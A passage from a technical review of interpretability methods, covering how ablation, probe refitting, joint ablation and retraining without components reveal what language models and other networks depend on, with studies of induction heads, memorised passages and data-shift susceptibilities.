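In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang checked whether information survived ablation by training a new probe after each one. The models were small networks trained on tasks such as *parity*, which requires tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Deleting the direction that the first probe used left the new probe's accuracy within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 cases. In those cases the information had survived, so the effect of the ablation couldn't show whether the model needed it.

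A layer can also retain information when removing a component has a large effect. On a bracket-matching task, deleting one direction reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, yet a new probe could still read the answer perfectly. The model depended on that particular direction even though the layer still contained the information.

Jiang removed more of it by training a probe, deleting its direction and repeating this on what remained. Jiang stopped when a new probe did no better than chance or when the number of deleted directions reached a limit. In two pretrained models that Jiang had trained further on parity, Jiang had to remove up to 256 of the 768 dimensions.

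| Model | Relative accuracy lost, probe directions deleted | Relative accuracy lost, random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba 130M | 0.89 | 0.013 |

Relative accuracy measures only accuracy above chance. For example, on a task where guessing gives 50 percent, a loss of 0.71 in relative accuracy would take a model from 100 percent to 64.5 percent. By comparison, deleting a single direction from Pythia lowered accuracy by an average of at most 3.6 percentage points at any layer.

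The exact sizes are uncertain. Results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba. Also, most deletions in the pretrained models reached the limit while a probe could still recover some of the information, so complete removal might do more damage.

The same issue affects single neurons, such as the German detectors that Quirke and colleagues ablated one at a time. After one is ablated, the others may still clearly indicate that the text is German. A small loss gap would then show that the model can do without that neuron, but not that it can predict German text without information about which language it is in.

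### What a near-zero loss gap supports

A near-zero gap is evidence only that, with this replacement and on this data category, the rest of the trained network predicts about as well without the component's normal output. The component may still contribute to the intact model's predictions. A researcher should first check whether the component has a substantial direct effect and whether the losses on individual tokens changed in opposite directions. Further experiments can then test for backups, an unsuitable replacement value or incomplete removal.

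**Joint ablation** tests for backups, but there are too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) narrow the search by starting from components the researcher already considers important. They measure the effect of ablating every other component twice, once with the important ones present and once with them removed. The components whose effect grows most are the likely backups. Measured in loss, this growth is the interaction from the earlier two-component example, where B's gap rose from 0.1 to 0.9 nats once A was removed.

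In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers changed the correct name's lead, which started at 2.57, by only 0.28. This test used a different set of prompts from Wang and colleagues'. Removing the name movers together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The search ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, while the best method that used only the intact model did so 67 percent of the time.

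The search has to start from the right components. When Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the success rate fell to about 40 percent, slightly worse than chance. They also prove that the measurements normally taken from an intact model can be identical for a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component, so no ranking based on those measurements could tell the two apart.

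A joint ablation removes more of the network, so it needs a control of the same size. One can also remove the name movers but freeze the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The backups then contribute what they normally do but can't compensate. When Gong and colleagues did this with the heads their search had found, the lead fell sharply.

Even a detailed search can miss backups. Wang and colleagues' final circuit had 26 heads, including the eight backups. They then searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. When they removed the group with the largest difference they found, the circuit's lead and the full model's lead differed by 3.09, or 87 percent of the intact model's lead. This suggests that the full model had other ways to do the task.

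**Graded doses** test whether the result depends on one replacement value. For example, a researcher can move a neuron's activation in steps from its German value to its English value instead of using only the German average. A gap that stays near zero at every step is stronger evidence than a near-zero gap at one dose. It still can't rule out a backup that compensates equally well at every dose, so this test doesn't replace joint ablation. Ahmad and colleagues found that the straight-line pattern usually broke down at doses far outside the normal range, which makes those results harder to interpret.

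**Refitting a probe** after the removal tests whether the information is gone. If the new probe is as accurate as the original, a near-zero gap can't show that the model works without that information. If the new probe falls to chance and the model still performs well, there is much stronger evidence that the model doesn't need the information. Jiang found one such case in a four-layer Mamba model trained on parity. After 23 directions were removed from its last layer, a new probe scored 51.4 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, but the model solved the task as well as before. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so this result shows only that the model didn't need a linearly readable version of the answer at that layer.

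## Would a model trained without the component do worse?

Ablation can't show how well a model would have learned to predict a data category D without a component c. That takes a second model, M′, trained from scratch without c on the same data as the original model M. The loss gap used so far is the *removal gap*, and the comparison with M′ gives the *retraining gap*:

$$\text{retraining gap} = L(M', D) - L(M, D)$$

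The removal gap is usually larger than the retraining gap. With the right weights, a network that lacks the component can compute the same thing as the ablated model, in which the component is fixed at a constant. So if training finds the best weights, M′ must predict the training text at least as well as the ablated model does. Real training doesn't always find them, and the argument applies to the average over all the training text, so the retraining gap can still be larger on one category. It can also be larger if the component helps the model learn something early in training but has little use by the end.

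Training starts from random weights, so no neuron has a fixed role in advance. If EleutherAI had trained Pythia 70M without neuron 669 in layer 3, another neuron would probably have become the German detector that the model's predictions gradually came to depend on. An informative experiment therefore has to leave out many components at once, or prevent any component from learning the function.

### Removing blocks and retraining without them

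Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, measured both gaps in networks that label each position on a chromosome with the population it came from. The networks are convolutional, so each block computes its output at a position from a window around that position. One block covers 9 positions, and the nine blocks together cover 2,049 of the 4,096 positions in a sequence. Tian removed the eight blocks that widen the window.

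In simulated genomes, removing the blocks from the trained network lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, but a network trained without them was only 4.2 points less accurate than the full one. Ablation therefore overstated the blocks' contribution 8.3-fold. In real genomes, the drops were 29.2 and 1.8 points, a 16.1-fold difference. This second ratio is rough, because the 1.8-point drop has a standard deviation of about 1 point over three training runs.

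The cause was the networks' normalisation layers, which rescale each value x_t by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

$$z_t = \gamma\,\frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The normalisation layers in these networks computed μ and σ over the whole sequence, so every position received a summary of all 4,096 positions, however narrow its window. This summary was very informative because labels came in long runs. The real-genome sequences averaged 0.13 label changes each, so most had a single label throughout. A one-block network trained from scratch learns to read that label from the summary. Ablation removes the other eight blocks along with their normalisation layers, and leaves one block whose weights were trained to work with them.

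Adding the same amount to every input leaves z_t unchanged, so the small effects of all the other positions must together exactly cancel the direct effect of x_t. This route is easy to overlook because changing the input at one distant position barely affects z_t.

Tian confirmed the explanation by changing only the normalisation. These results are for simulated genomes at one level of difficulty.

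| Source of the mean and standard deviation | Accuracy lost, blocks removed | Accuracy lost, trained without them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 42.5 points | 37.4 points | 1.1 |
| Each position separately | 43.7 points | 37.4 points | 1.2 |
| Many sequences during training, fixed values afterwards | 46.6 points | 36.9 points | 1.3 |
| Whole sequence, one channel at a time | 41.7 points | 4.2 points | 9.8 |
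| Whole sequence, channels in groups | 41.0 points | 4.5 points | 9.1 |

The damage from removal is similar in every row. Only retraining reveals that the last two networks had a substitute available.

Ablation also overstated how much more the harder versions of the task depend on a wide window. In a test that removed fewer blocks, the share of above-chance accuracy that survived removal fell from 79 percent on the easiest version to 28 percent on the hardest. With retraining, the share fell only from 97 to 90 percent.

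Neither ratio can serve as a correction factor for language models. Transformers usually normalise each token's vector separately, so their normalisation passes no information between tokens. They also have attention, which already does this. When Tian tried both kinds of normalisation in a transformer on a synthetic task, accuracy differed by only about 0.2 points. A transformer may still have other substitutes, such as spare attention heads, and only experiments on language models can show how much these compensate for a missing component.

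### What induction heads do

The best-studied case in language models is the *induction head*, an attention head that continues repeated text. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a story, an induction head raises the model's probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". This lowers the loss if the name is "Dursley" again, but raises it if the name is "Potter".

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers, so a standard one-layer transformer can't implement it. A *previous-token head* first records at each position which token came just before it. The induction head then attends to positions where that record matches the current token and copies the token there.

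Researchers identify induction heads with a sequence of s random tokens followed by the same sequence again. The *prefix-matching score* is the average attention that a head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argued that such heads might account for most *in-context learning*, which it defined as the drop in loss as a model sees more of a text. It measured this with the *in-context learning score*, written here so that a higher value means more learning:

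$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

L_50 and L_500 are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage, and the score is L_50 − L_500. In models with at least two layers, the score jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats early in training, just as induction heads formed.

The score is a difference between two losses, so ablating a component changes it by the component's loss gap on 50th tokens minus its gap on 500th tokens. Ablating a head that matters equally at both positions leaves the score unchanged. In small attention-only models, ablating most of the other heads raised the score, probably because the damage made some tokens harder to predict without in-context learning, which could then reduce the loss by more.

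### Full and pattern-preserving ablation

*Full ablation* is ordinary zero ablation, in which everything after the head can change in response. In *pattern-preserving ablation*, the researcher saves every head's attention weights in a normal run, then zeroes one head in a second run while forcing the others to use the saved weights. Later heads attend to the same positions as before, and only the content they copy can change.

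Whether an ablation freezes the attention weights matters most for previous-token heads, whose output determines where an induction head attends. With the weights frozen, the induction head still attends to the right place, so the ablation misses this part of the previous-token head's role. Freezing also stops later heads from compensating by attending elsewhere. In a model without MLP blocks, it makes the final logits a sum of the heads' separate contributions, apart from a rescaling, so single-head ablations are easier to interpret. The paper's main results use pattern-preserving ablations, which freeze the attention weights.

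The paper studied 34 models but ablated heads only in the small ones, because the compute required grows faster than model size. The ratings in the last column come from the paper.

| Models | Size | Heads ablated? | Evidence that induction heads do most in-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1 to 6 layers | Yes | Strong, causal |
| With MLP blocks | 1 to 6 layers | Yes | Medium, causal |
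| Full-scale | 13 million to 13 billion parameters | No | Medium, correlational |

In the attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. For the full-scale models, the main evidence was that induction heads and the jump in the score appeared at the same time. Something else that formed then could have caused both.

One experiment changed the training itself. An attention head compares the current position with a vector at each earlier position, called a key, to decide where to attend. The researchers let each head mix a position's key with the key before it:

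$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; a\,k_j + (1 - a)\,k_{j-1}$$

where training sets a between 0 and 1 for each head. A single layer can then do induction. One-layer models now showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier. This is good evidence that making induction easier brings the improvement forward. It can't show what a large model would do without induction, because it adds the mechanism instead of taking it away.

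Later ablations cover somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all the induction heads in three models as they learned to predict synthetic sequences from context. Accuracy fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and dropped severely in the one with 3 billion, while zeroing the same number of random heads had little effect. The dependence is narrower on meaningful text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models without their token-copying heads paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied word for word, because separate heads that copy whole words still carried the meaning.

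### Induction heads and function-vector heads

In-context learning also commonly means the ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. *Function-vector heads* are attention heads whose output represents the task, such as "give the capital of this country". To find them, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples, patch in a head's average output from prompts with correct examples, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

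In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used mean ablation and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. They used separate tasks to find function-vector heads and to test the ablations.

Removing the top induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did. This fits the earlier view, but induction heads and function-vector heads are hard to separate. Few heads ranked in the top 2 percent on both scores, and in seven models none did, yet function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90 to 95 percent of all heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablation of induction heads while sparing the top 2 percent of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy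 about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot.

Sparing the shared heads also preserves any induction they perform. The result therefore shows that larger models can do these tasks without heads that specialise in induction, but it doesn't show that induction contributes nothing.

The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement with the earlier work. On the 50th-versus-500th-token score, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either kind did no more damage than removing random heads. The small-model result fits poorly with the strong effects in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, but that study used different models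 and a different ablation, and it did not leave the shared heads in place.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores that later declined, but no head changed from function-vector to induction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, preventing induction heads from forming could do great harm to few-shot learning, even though ablating them in a finished model would do little. They suggest testing this by removing the induction heads during training.

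### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a closely related experiment. They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. One was a normal model. For the other, they left a token out of the training loss whenever the same pair of tokens had already occurred in the passage:

$$\text{leave out } x_j \;\text{ if }\; (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \;\text{ for some } i < j$$

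If "Harry Potter" appears twice, for example, the second "Potter" stays in the model's input but doesn't contribute to the training loss. The rule excluded 31.7 percent of tokens from the loss.

The model trained with repeated pairs left out was much worse at copying. At the end of training, its accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66 percent lower than the normal model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80 percent, compared with 12 in the normal model. The smaller amount of training signal did not cause the drop in accuracy. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.7 percent in the normal model, 93.5 percent in a control that left out the same number of tokens at random, and 13.3 percent in the model without repeated pairs.

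Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 *abstractive* tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of picking it out of the question. Many questions share an answer, so the correct answer may still appear among the five examples. They therefore also used prompts whose examples excluded it.

| Tasks | Normal model, standard prompts | No reward for copying, standard prompts | Normal model, answer excluded | No reward for copying, answer excluded |
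|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

On standard prompts, the model trained without a reward for copying did almost as well overall as the normal model. It did much worse on *extractive* tasks, where the answer is in the question. When asked to choose the first of three words, it was right 19.1 percent of the time, compared with 94.9 percent for the normal model.

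The model's advantage when the prompt excludes the correct answer is harder to interpret. By the rule above, whatever followed the current token earlier in the passage is always wrong at the positions that count toward the loss, so the training removes the reward for copying and also teaches the model to avoid it. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the correct token on repeated text, compared with two in the normal model. Avoiding earlier answers helps in prompts that never contain the right one. If a task has only two possible answers, every example in such a prompt shows the wrong one.

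The linguistic tasks are better evidence, because excluding the answer hardly changed those scores. The model without a reward for copying formed the past tense correctly in 78.2 percent of cases, compared with 55.3 percent for the normal model. For plurals, the figures were 76.6 and 63.9 percent.

After 5,000 steps, loss on held-out text was 2.67 nats for the normal model, 2.70 for the random control and 3.76 for the model without a reward for copying. By the end of training, though, the model without that reward had a lower loss than the normal model at the positions Şahin and colleagues tested where copying could not give the answer. The overall gap of 1.09 nats between these two models probably overstates the effect of lacking induction heads alone, because the model without the reward had also learned to avoid repetition.

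These results count against a strong version of the stepping-stone conjecture. Function-vector heads still formed, and ablating them still had an effect. With the answer excluded, both models began to improve on abstractive tasks at about the same time. The sudden appearance of many strong induction heads is therefore not necessary for this kind of learning. A weaker version of the conjecture could still be true, because some induction remained and may have been enough.

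A stricter rule that also left out near-repetitions reduced copying by 89 percent. Accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9 percent with standard prompts and 12.8 percent with the answer excluded. But that rule excluded 52.5 percent of tokens, including some useful for learning things other than copying, so the decline could come from reduced copying or from the loss of that other training signal. The main comparison uses one training run per model, though two further runs and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

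### When training provides another way to copy

A model may form few induction heads because it has a better way to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with a copying mechanism built into the architecture. In one test, these models formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet copied more accurately. Ablating the induction heads of an ordinary model couldn't have shown that a different design would need so few.

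The removal gap also depends on how many components perform the same function. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of up to a billion parameters with equal compute, adding short repeated sequences of random tokens to the training text of some. These sequences increased induction-head activity, but removing the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer caused the largest relative drop in few-shot performance in the models trained only on natural text. They conclude that the added sequences spread induction over more heads, so the model depended less on the strongest ones.

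### Suppressing the heads themselves

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used both ablation and suppression during training to study why language models become worse at predicting human reading times after an early point in training. Their main measure was how much a model's loss on each word helps predict how long people take to read it.

They first ablated heads one at a time in five small models, using pattern-preserving ablation, and checked whether heads with higher prefix-matching scores had a larger effect on this measure. They ran the same check for heads whose attention follows grammatical links between words. Some of the 200 correlations looked strong, but none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

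They then trained two-layer models with a penalty on attention that matches the induction pattern:

$$L_{\text{penalised}} = L + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{copying pairs}} A_{ij}$$

The copying pairs came from repeated random sequences, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Almost no prefix matching developed under the penalty. Its effect on predictions of reading times was mixed, while a similar penalty on grammatical attention generally improved them. The comparison with ablation is imperfect because the ablations removed one head at a time from finished or partly trained models, whereas the penalty acted on all heads throughout training.

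The models with the copying penalty also had lower in-context learning scores, which is the more useful result for the question of loss. They did not develop a full substitute for induction heads, even though training could adjust everything else in the network. But they had only two layers, which left little room for a substitute to develop.

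## Which training examples are tied to which components?

Language models can recite some passages from their training data word for word. If a researcher uses one of these passages as the data category, the model is tested on text it was trained on. Ablation can then show which components the recitation depends on, and how much other memorised text depends on the same components. Finding out which training data shaped a component requires a different method, which starts from the data.

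### Neurons behind a single memorised image

A network can predict a random wrong label for an image only by memorising that image, so mislabelled images make a clean test case. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave wrong labels to 10 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then trained image classifiers on the set.

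Researchers looked for the neurons behind a prediction by setting neurons to zero one at a time until the prediction changed. At each step, they used gradients to pick the neuron whose removal should most harm the model's prediction for the chosen image and least harm its predictions for other training images. Changing the prediction took an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The neurons were scattered over many layers, although earlier work had placed memorisation in the last few.

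The lower count may be because predictions for mislabelled images are easier to change, rather than because the network stores these images more compactly. If a photograph of a truck is labelled "cat", the memorised label has to outweigh everything in the network that indicates a truck, so a little damage may be enough to change the prediction. But removing the neurons behind mislabelled images also did less harm to the rest of the training set than removing those behind correctly labelled images, which suggests that the neurons behind mislabelled images are more specific to them.

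Maini and colleagues then trained networks to keep memorised examples in a known place. Some neurons were active for every image, and each image had a few extra neurons that were active only when the network trained on that image. After training, the researchers set all the extra neurons to zero.

| Image set | Accuracy on mislabelled training images | Accuracy on correctly labelled training images | Accuracy on new images |
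|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |

Accuracy on the mislabelled images fell below the 10 percent expected from guessing, presumably because the networks now recognised what the images showed. Most of the correctly labelled images the networks forgot were ambiguous or unusual. Training can therefore confine memorisation to chosen neurons, much as Shilov and colleagues later did with biology in a language model, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training does this.

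### Erasing one passage from a language model

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) collected passages that language models could reproduce almost exactly from their opening words, including postal addresses, Bible verses and famous poems. For each passage, they selected a small share of the MLP neurons in each layer and set them to zero. They then measured how many of the tokens after the opening words the model still predicted correctly, both in that passage and in all the other memorised passages.

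They compared five ways to select the neurons. Two of them, Hard Concrete and Slimming, learn a mask over all the neurons at once. Hard Concrete switches off as many neurons as it can while the model still recites the passage, and selects those that have to stay on. The other three score each neuron separately, by its activation, by an estimate from gradients, or by ablating it alone. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing 0.5 percent of neurons, which is about 1,500 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

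| Selection method | GPT-2 XL, target passage | GPT-2 XL, other passages | Pythia 6.9B, target passage | Pythia 6.9B, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Ablating each neuron alone | 46.1 | 4.8 | – | – |
| Activation | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

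Every method found neurons that mattered far more to the target passage than random neurons did, but none erased the target without damaging other passages. Removing more neurons made the damage less specific. When Hard Concrete selected 0.1 percent of the neurons in Pythia 6.9B, removing them reduced accuracy on the target 7.7 times as much as on the other passages. At 0.5 percent, that ratio fell to 3.9. Ablating neurons one at a time did not find the most damaging set, which fits the earlier evidence that separate effects predict joint effects poorly.

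When removing the neurons for one passage harmed recall of others, the affected passages often had similar content. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one address also harmed recall of other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues suggest that the method may fail to find the neurons specific to a passage, or that the model may store related passages in shared neurons.

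They also tested the methods on passages whose location they knew. They picked a random 0.1 or 1 percent of neurons and trained only the vectors that those neurons add to the residual stream, until the model had memorised a new sentence. Hard Concrete recovered more than 80 percent of the trained neurons in three of four models when it selected 0.5 percent of all neurons. This makes shared storage more plausible, because the method can find a passage's neurons when they form a small, separate group. But a sentence forced into a few neurons may be much easier to locate than one learned in ordinary training.

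Some of the overlap may come from general language ability. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes earlier work in which certain tokens at the start of a passage triggered memorised tokens later on, and the model predicted the remaining tokens as it would in any text. An ablation that damages ordinary prediction would also reduce recall of every passage that the model reproduces partly in this way.

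### Memorisation in rarely used weight directions

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for what memorised passages have in common instead of selecting neurons for each passage. They used *curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction.

Earlier studies had linked memorised examples to high curvature. Merullo and colleagues point out that the sharp directions differ from one example to the next, so each looks flat when curvature is averaged over all the examples. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 passages. A direction that every passage uses might have a curvature of 1 on each, for an average of 1. A direction used only to recite one passage might have a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.1.

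They split each MLP weight matrix W into pieces:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{curvature of piece } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

Here v_j is a direction in the matrix's input, and μ_j is the average squared size of the input along it. Similarly, u_i is a direction in the output, and λ_i is the average squared size of the loss gradient along it. The coefficient C_ij is the amount of each piece in W. A piece has high average curvature if, on typical text, the input is large along v_j and the loss is sensitive to changes in the output along u_i.

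In one layer of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public training data, the input directions in the flatter half responded 23 percent more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while those in the top tenth responded 26 percent more strongly to other text. When Merullo and colleagues ablated the low-curvature pieces by setting their C_ij to zero, the model recited much less memorised text, including passages that nobody had singled out for removal. The edit suppressed those passages far better than BalancedSubnet, a method from *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* that needs examples of what to remove, and it left the model with lower perplexity.

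The edit also harmed arithmetic and recall of facts, but not logical reasoning or answering questions from a supplied text. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on narrow, specialised directions even for sums the model has never seen, so the harm to arithmetic doesn't show that the model recites memorised answers. The ranking also depends on the roughly 20 million tokens they used to measure curvature, and a direction that serves only arithmetic will look flat if those tokens contain little arithmetic.

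### Why ablation can't identify the training data

Ablation can't show which training data produced a component, because its results depend only on the model's final weights. If two training runs on different data ended with identical weights, every ablation would give the same result in both models. The source of a memorised passage is usually obvious because a long exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but finding that match requires comparing the passage with the training data, which ablation doesn't do. A neuron that detects German can't be traced this way because it doesn't match any particular document.

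For a component like this, researchers first estimate which training data matters, then retrain a few models on altered data to check the estimate.

### How a component responds to a shift in the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, consider what would happen if the training data contained slightly more of one kind of text, such as code. If q is the original distribution and q′ is code, the shifted distribution is

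$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$$

where h is the share moved to code. A component's *susceptibility* measures how fast its expected behaviour changes as h increases from zero.

The expectation is over possible weights. Training produces one set of weights, w*, but many nearby settings predict nearly as well. Baker and colleagues give each setting w a probability that is higher when its loss is low and when it is close to w*:

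$$p_h(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_h(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

L_h is the loss on the shifted data, nβ sets how strongly low loss counts, and γ sets how strongly closeness counts. The behaviour of a component C is the change in loss on the original data when only C's weights move:

$$\phi_C(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$$

The susceptibility is then

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi_C]\,\Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\; L' - L\big)$$

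where L′ is the loss on code. The covariance appears because adding code to the data makes settings that predict code badly less probable. If those are also the settings where the change to C does the most overall harm, the expected harm falls and the susceptibility is negative.

The covariance involves only the original distribution, so researchers can estimate it without retraining. They use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which starts from the trained weights w* and repeatedly takes a small gradient step, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards w*. They calculate the covariance from the losses at 100 or 200 points in each of four runs. Each component needs its own runs, in which only its weights change.

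Replacing L′ with the loss on a single token gives a susceptibility for that token. In an invented example, a researcher samples three settings of one head's weights.

| Sampled setting | Rise in average loss | Loss on token A minus average loss | Loss on token B minus average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The susceptibility is −0.0013 for token A and +0.0013 for token B. Changes to the head that harm the model overall also make A harder to predict, so Baker and colleagues would say that the head *expresses* A. The same changes make B easier to predict, so the head *suppresses* B. They apply these terms after subtracting the head's average susceptibility over all tokens.

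### What susceptibilities show in small models

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer model with 3 million parameters, 16 attention heads and no MLP blocks. They calculated each head's susceptibility to 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation. The first pattern, which mostly separates the starts of words from their ends, was nearly the same for every head. It explained 95 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99 percent in the second.

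The second pattern explained only 1.8 and 0.4 percent, but it separated the heads that continue repeated text, and the first-layer heads they rely on, from all the others. The same grouping appeared in four models trained from different random starts. The heads in this induction circuit tended to express repeated sequences relative to the other heads.

One first-layer head had an unusually negative susceptibility to code from GitHub. Baker and colleagues compared it with a neighbouring head and traced about a third of the difference in negative susceptibility to the space character, which is common in code. A large susceptibility to code therefore doesn't mean that a head has anything to do with programming. Susceptibility can also depend on context. For another head, the token "to" had a positive susceptibility as an English word and a negative one inside LaTeX commands.

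Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to Pythia 14M in *Towards Spectroscopy*. They calculated every head's susceptibility to 780,000 tokens and grouped tokens that produced similar responses. They found 510 clusters, including clusters of words that start sentences, exponents in formulas and commas in lists of email addresses. Half of the clusters matched a sparse-autoencoder feature from Pythia 70M, so two very different methods found some of the same categories. Tokens in the same cluster also produced similar responses in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Baker and colleagues estimated the cost of analysing every head in a model of that size at about $5,000 per checkpoint.

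### Patterning: changing the data to change a circuit

Susceptibilities describe how a trained model would respond to a small shift in its data. They say something about the origin of a circuit only if larger changes, made from the start of training, have the predicted effect. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this by running the calculation in reverse. If dh lists small changes to the data and dμ lists the resulting changes in the components, then

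$$d\mu = \chi\, dh \qquad\text{and}\qquad dh = \chi^{+}\, d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

Here χ is the table of susceptibilities, and its pseudoinverse χ⁺ gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired change in the components.

For the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model, the calculation leads to reweighting tokens according to the second pattern. Wang and Murfet multiplied the training loss on the tokens most closely tied to the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each setting. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while weights of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and more strongly. Models with the normal weight of 1 usually had one induction head, and those with a weight of 4 often had three.

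This is good evidence that those tokens drive the circuit's formation, but weaker evidence that susceptibilities are needed to find them, because none of the four settings reweighted a random set of tokens or a set chosen by a simpler rule. Şahin and colleagues had already suppressed most copying with a simple rule, which left repeated pairs of tokens out of the training loss.

In a second experiment, small transformers learned to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data contained no strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. Testing the network on the missing strings shows which rule it learned, because only a network that checks nesting rejects them.

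Wang and Murfet predicted which rule training would favour from the *local learning coefficient*, which measures how tightly low loss constrains the weights around a solution. In their theory, training favours the solution with the lower coefficient among those with equal loss. They used susceptibilities to find strings that should raise the coefficient of one solution more than the other, added similar strings to the data and trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

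| Strings added | Intended effect | Measured effect on the coefficients | Average accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 31.0% |
| Almost nested | Raise the coefficient for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.4% |
| Almost equal counts | Raise the coefficient for counting | Fell for both, and more for nesting | 49.7% |

Both additions moved the networks towards the intended rule, but the second did so for a reason the researchers had not predicted. They think the change to the data may have been too large for a calculation that assumes tiny changes. A successful retraining test can therefore confirm that the data had the desired effect without confirming the theory's explanation for it.

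### Influence functions for one component

An *influence function* estimates how giving one training example more weight would change the trained model. At the end of training, the average gradient of the loss is approximately zero. Adding a small extra weight ε to example z upsets this balance, and the weights θ settle at a new point:

$$d\theta = -\,\varepsilon\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

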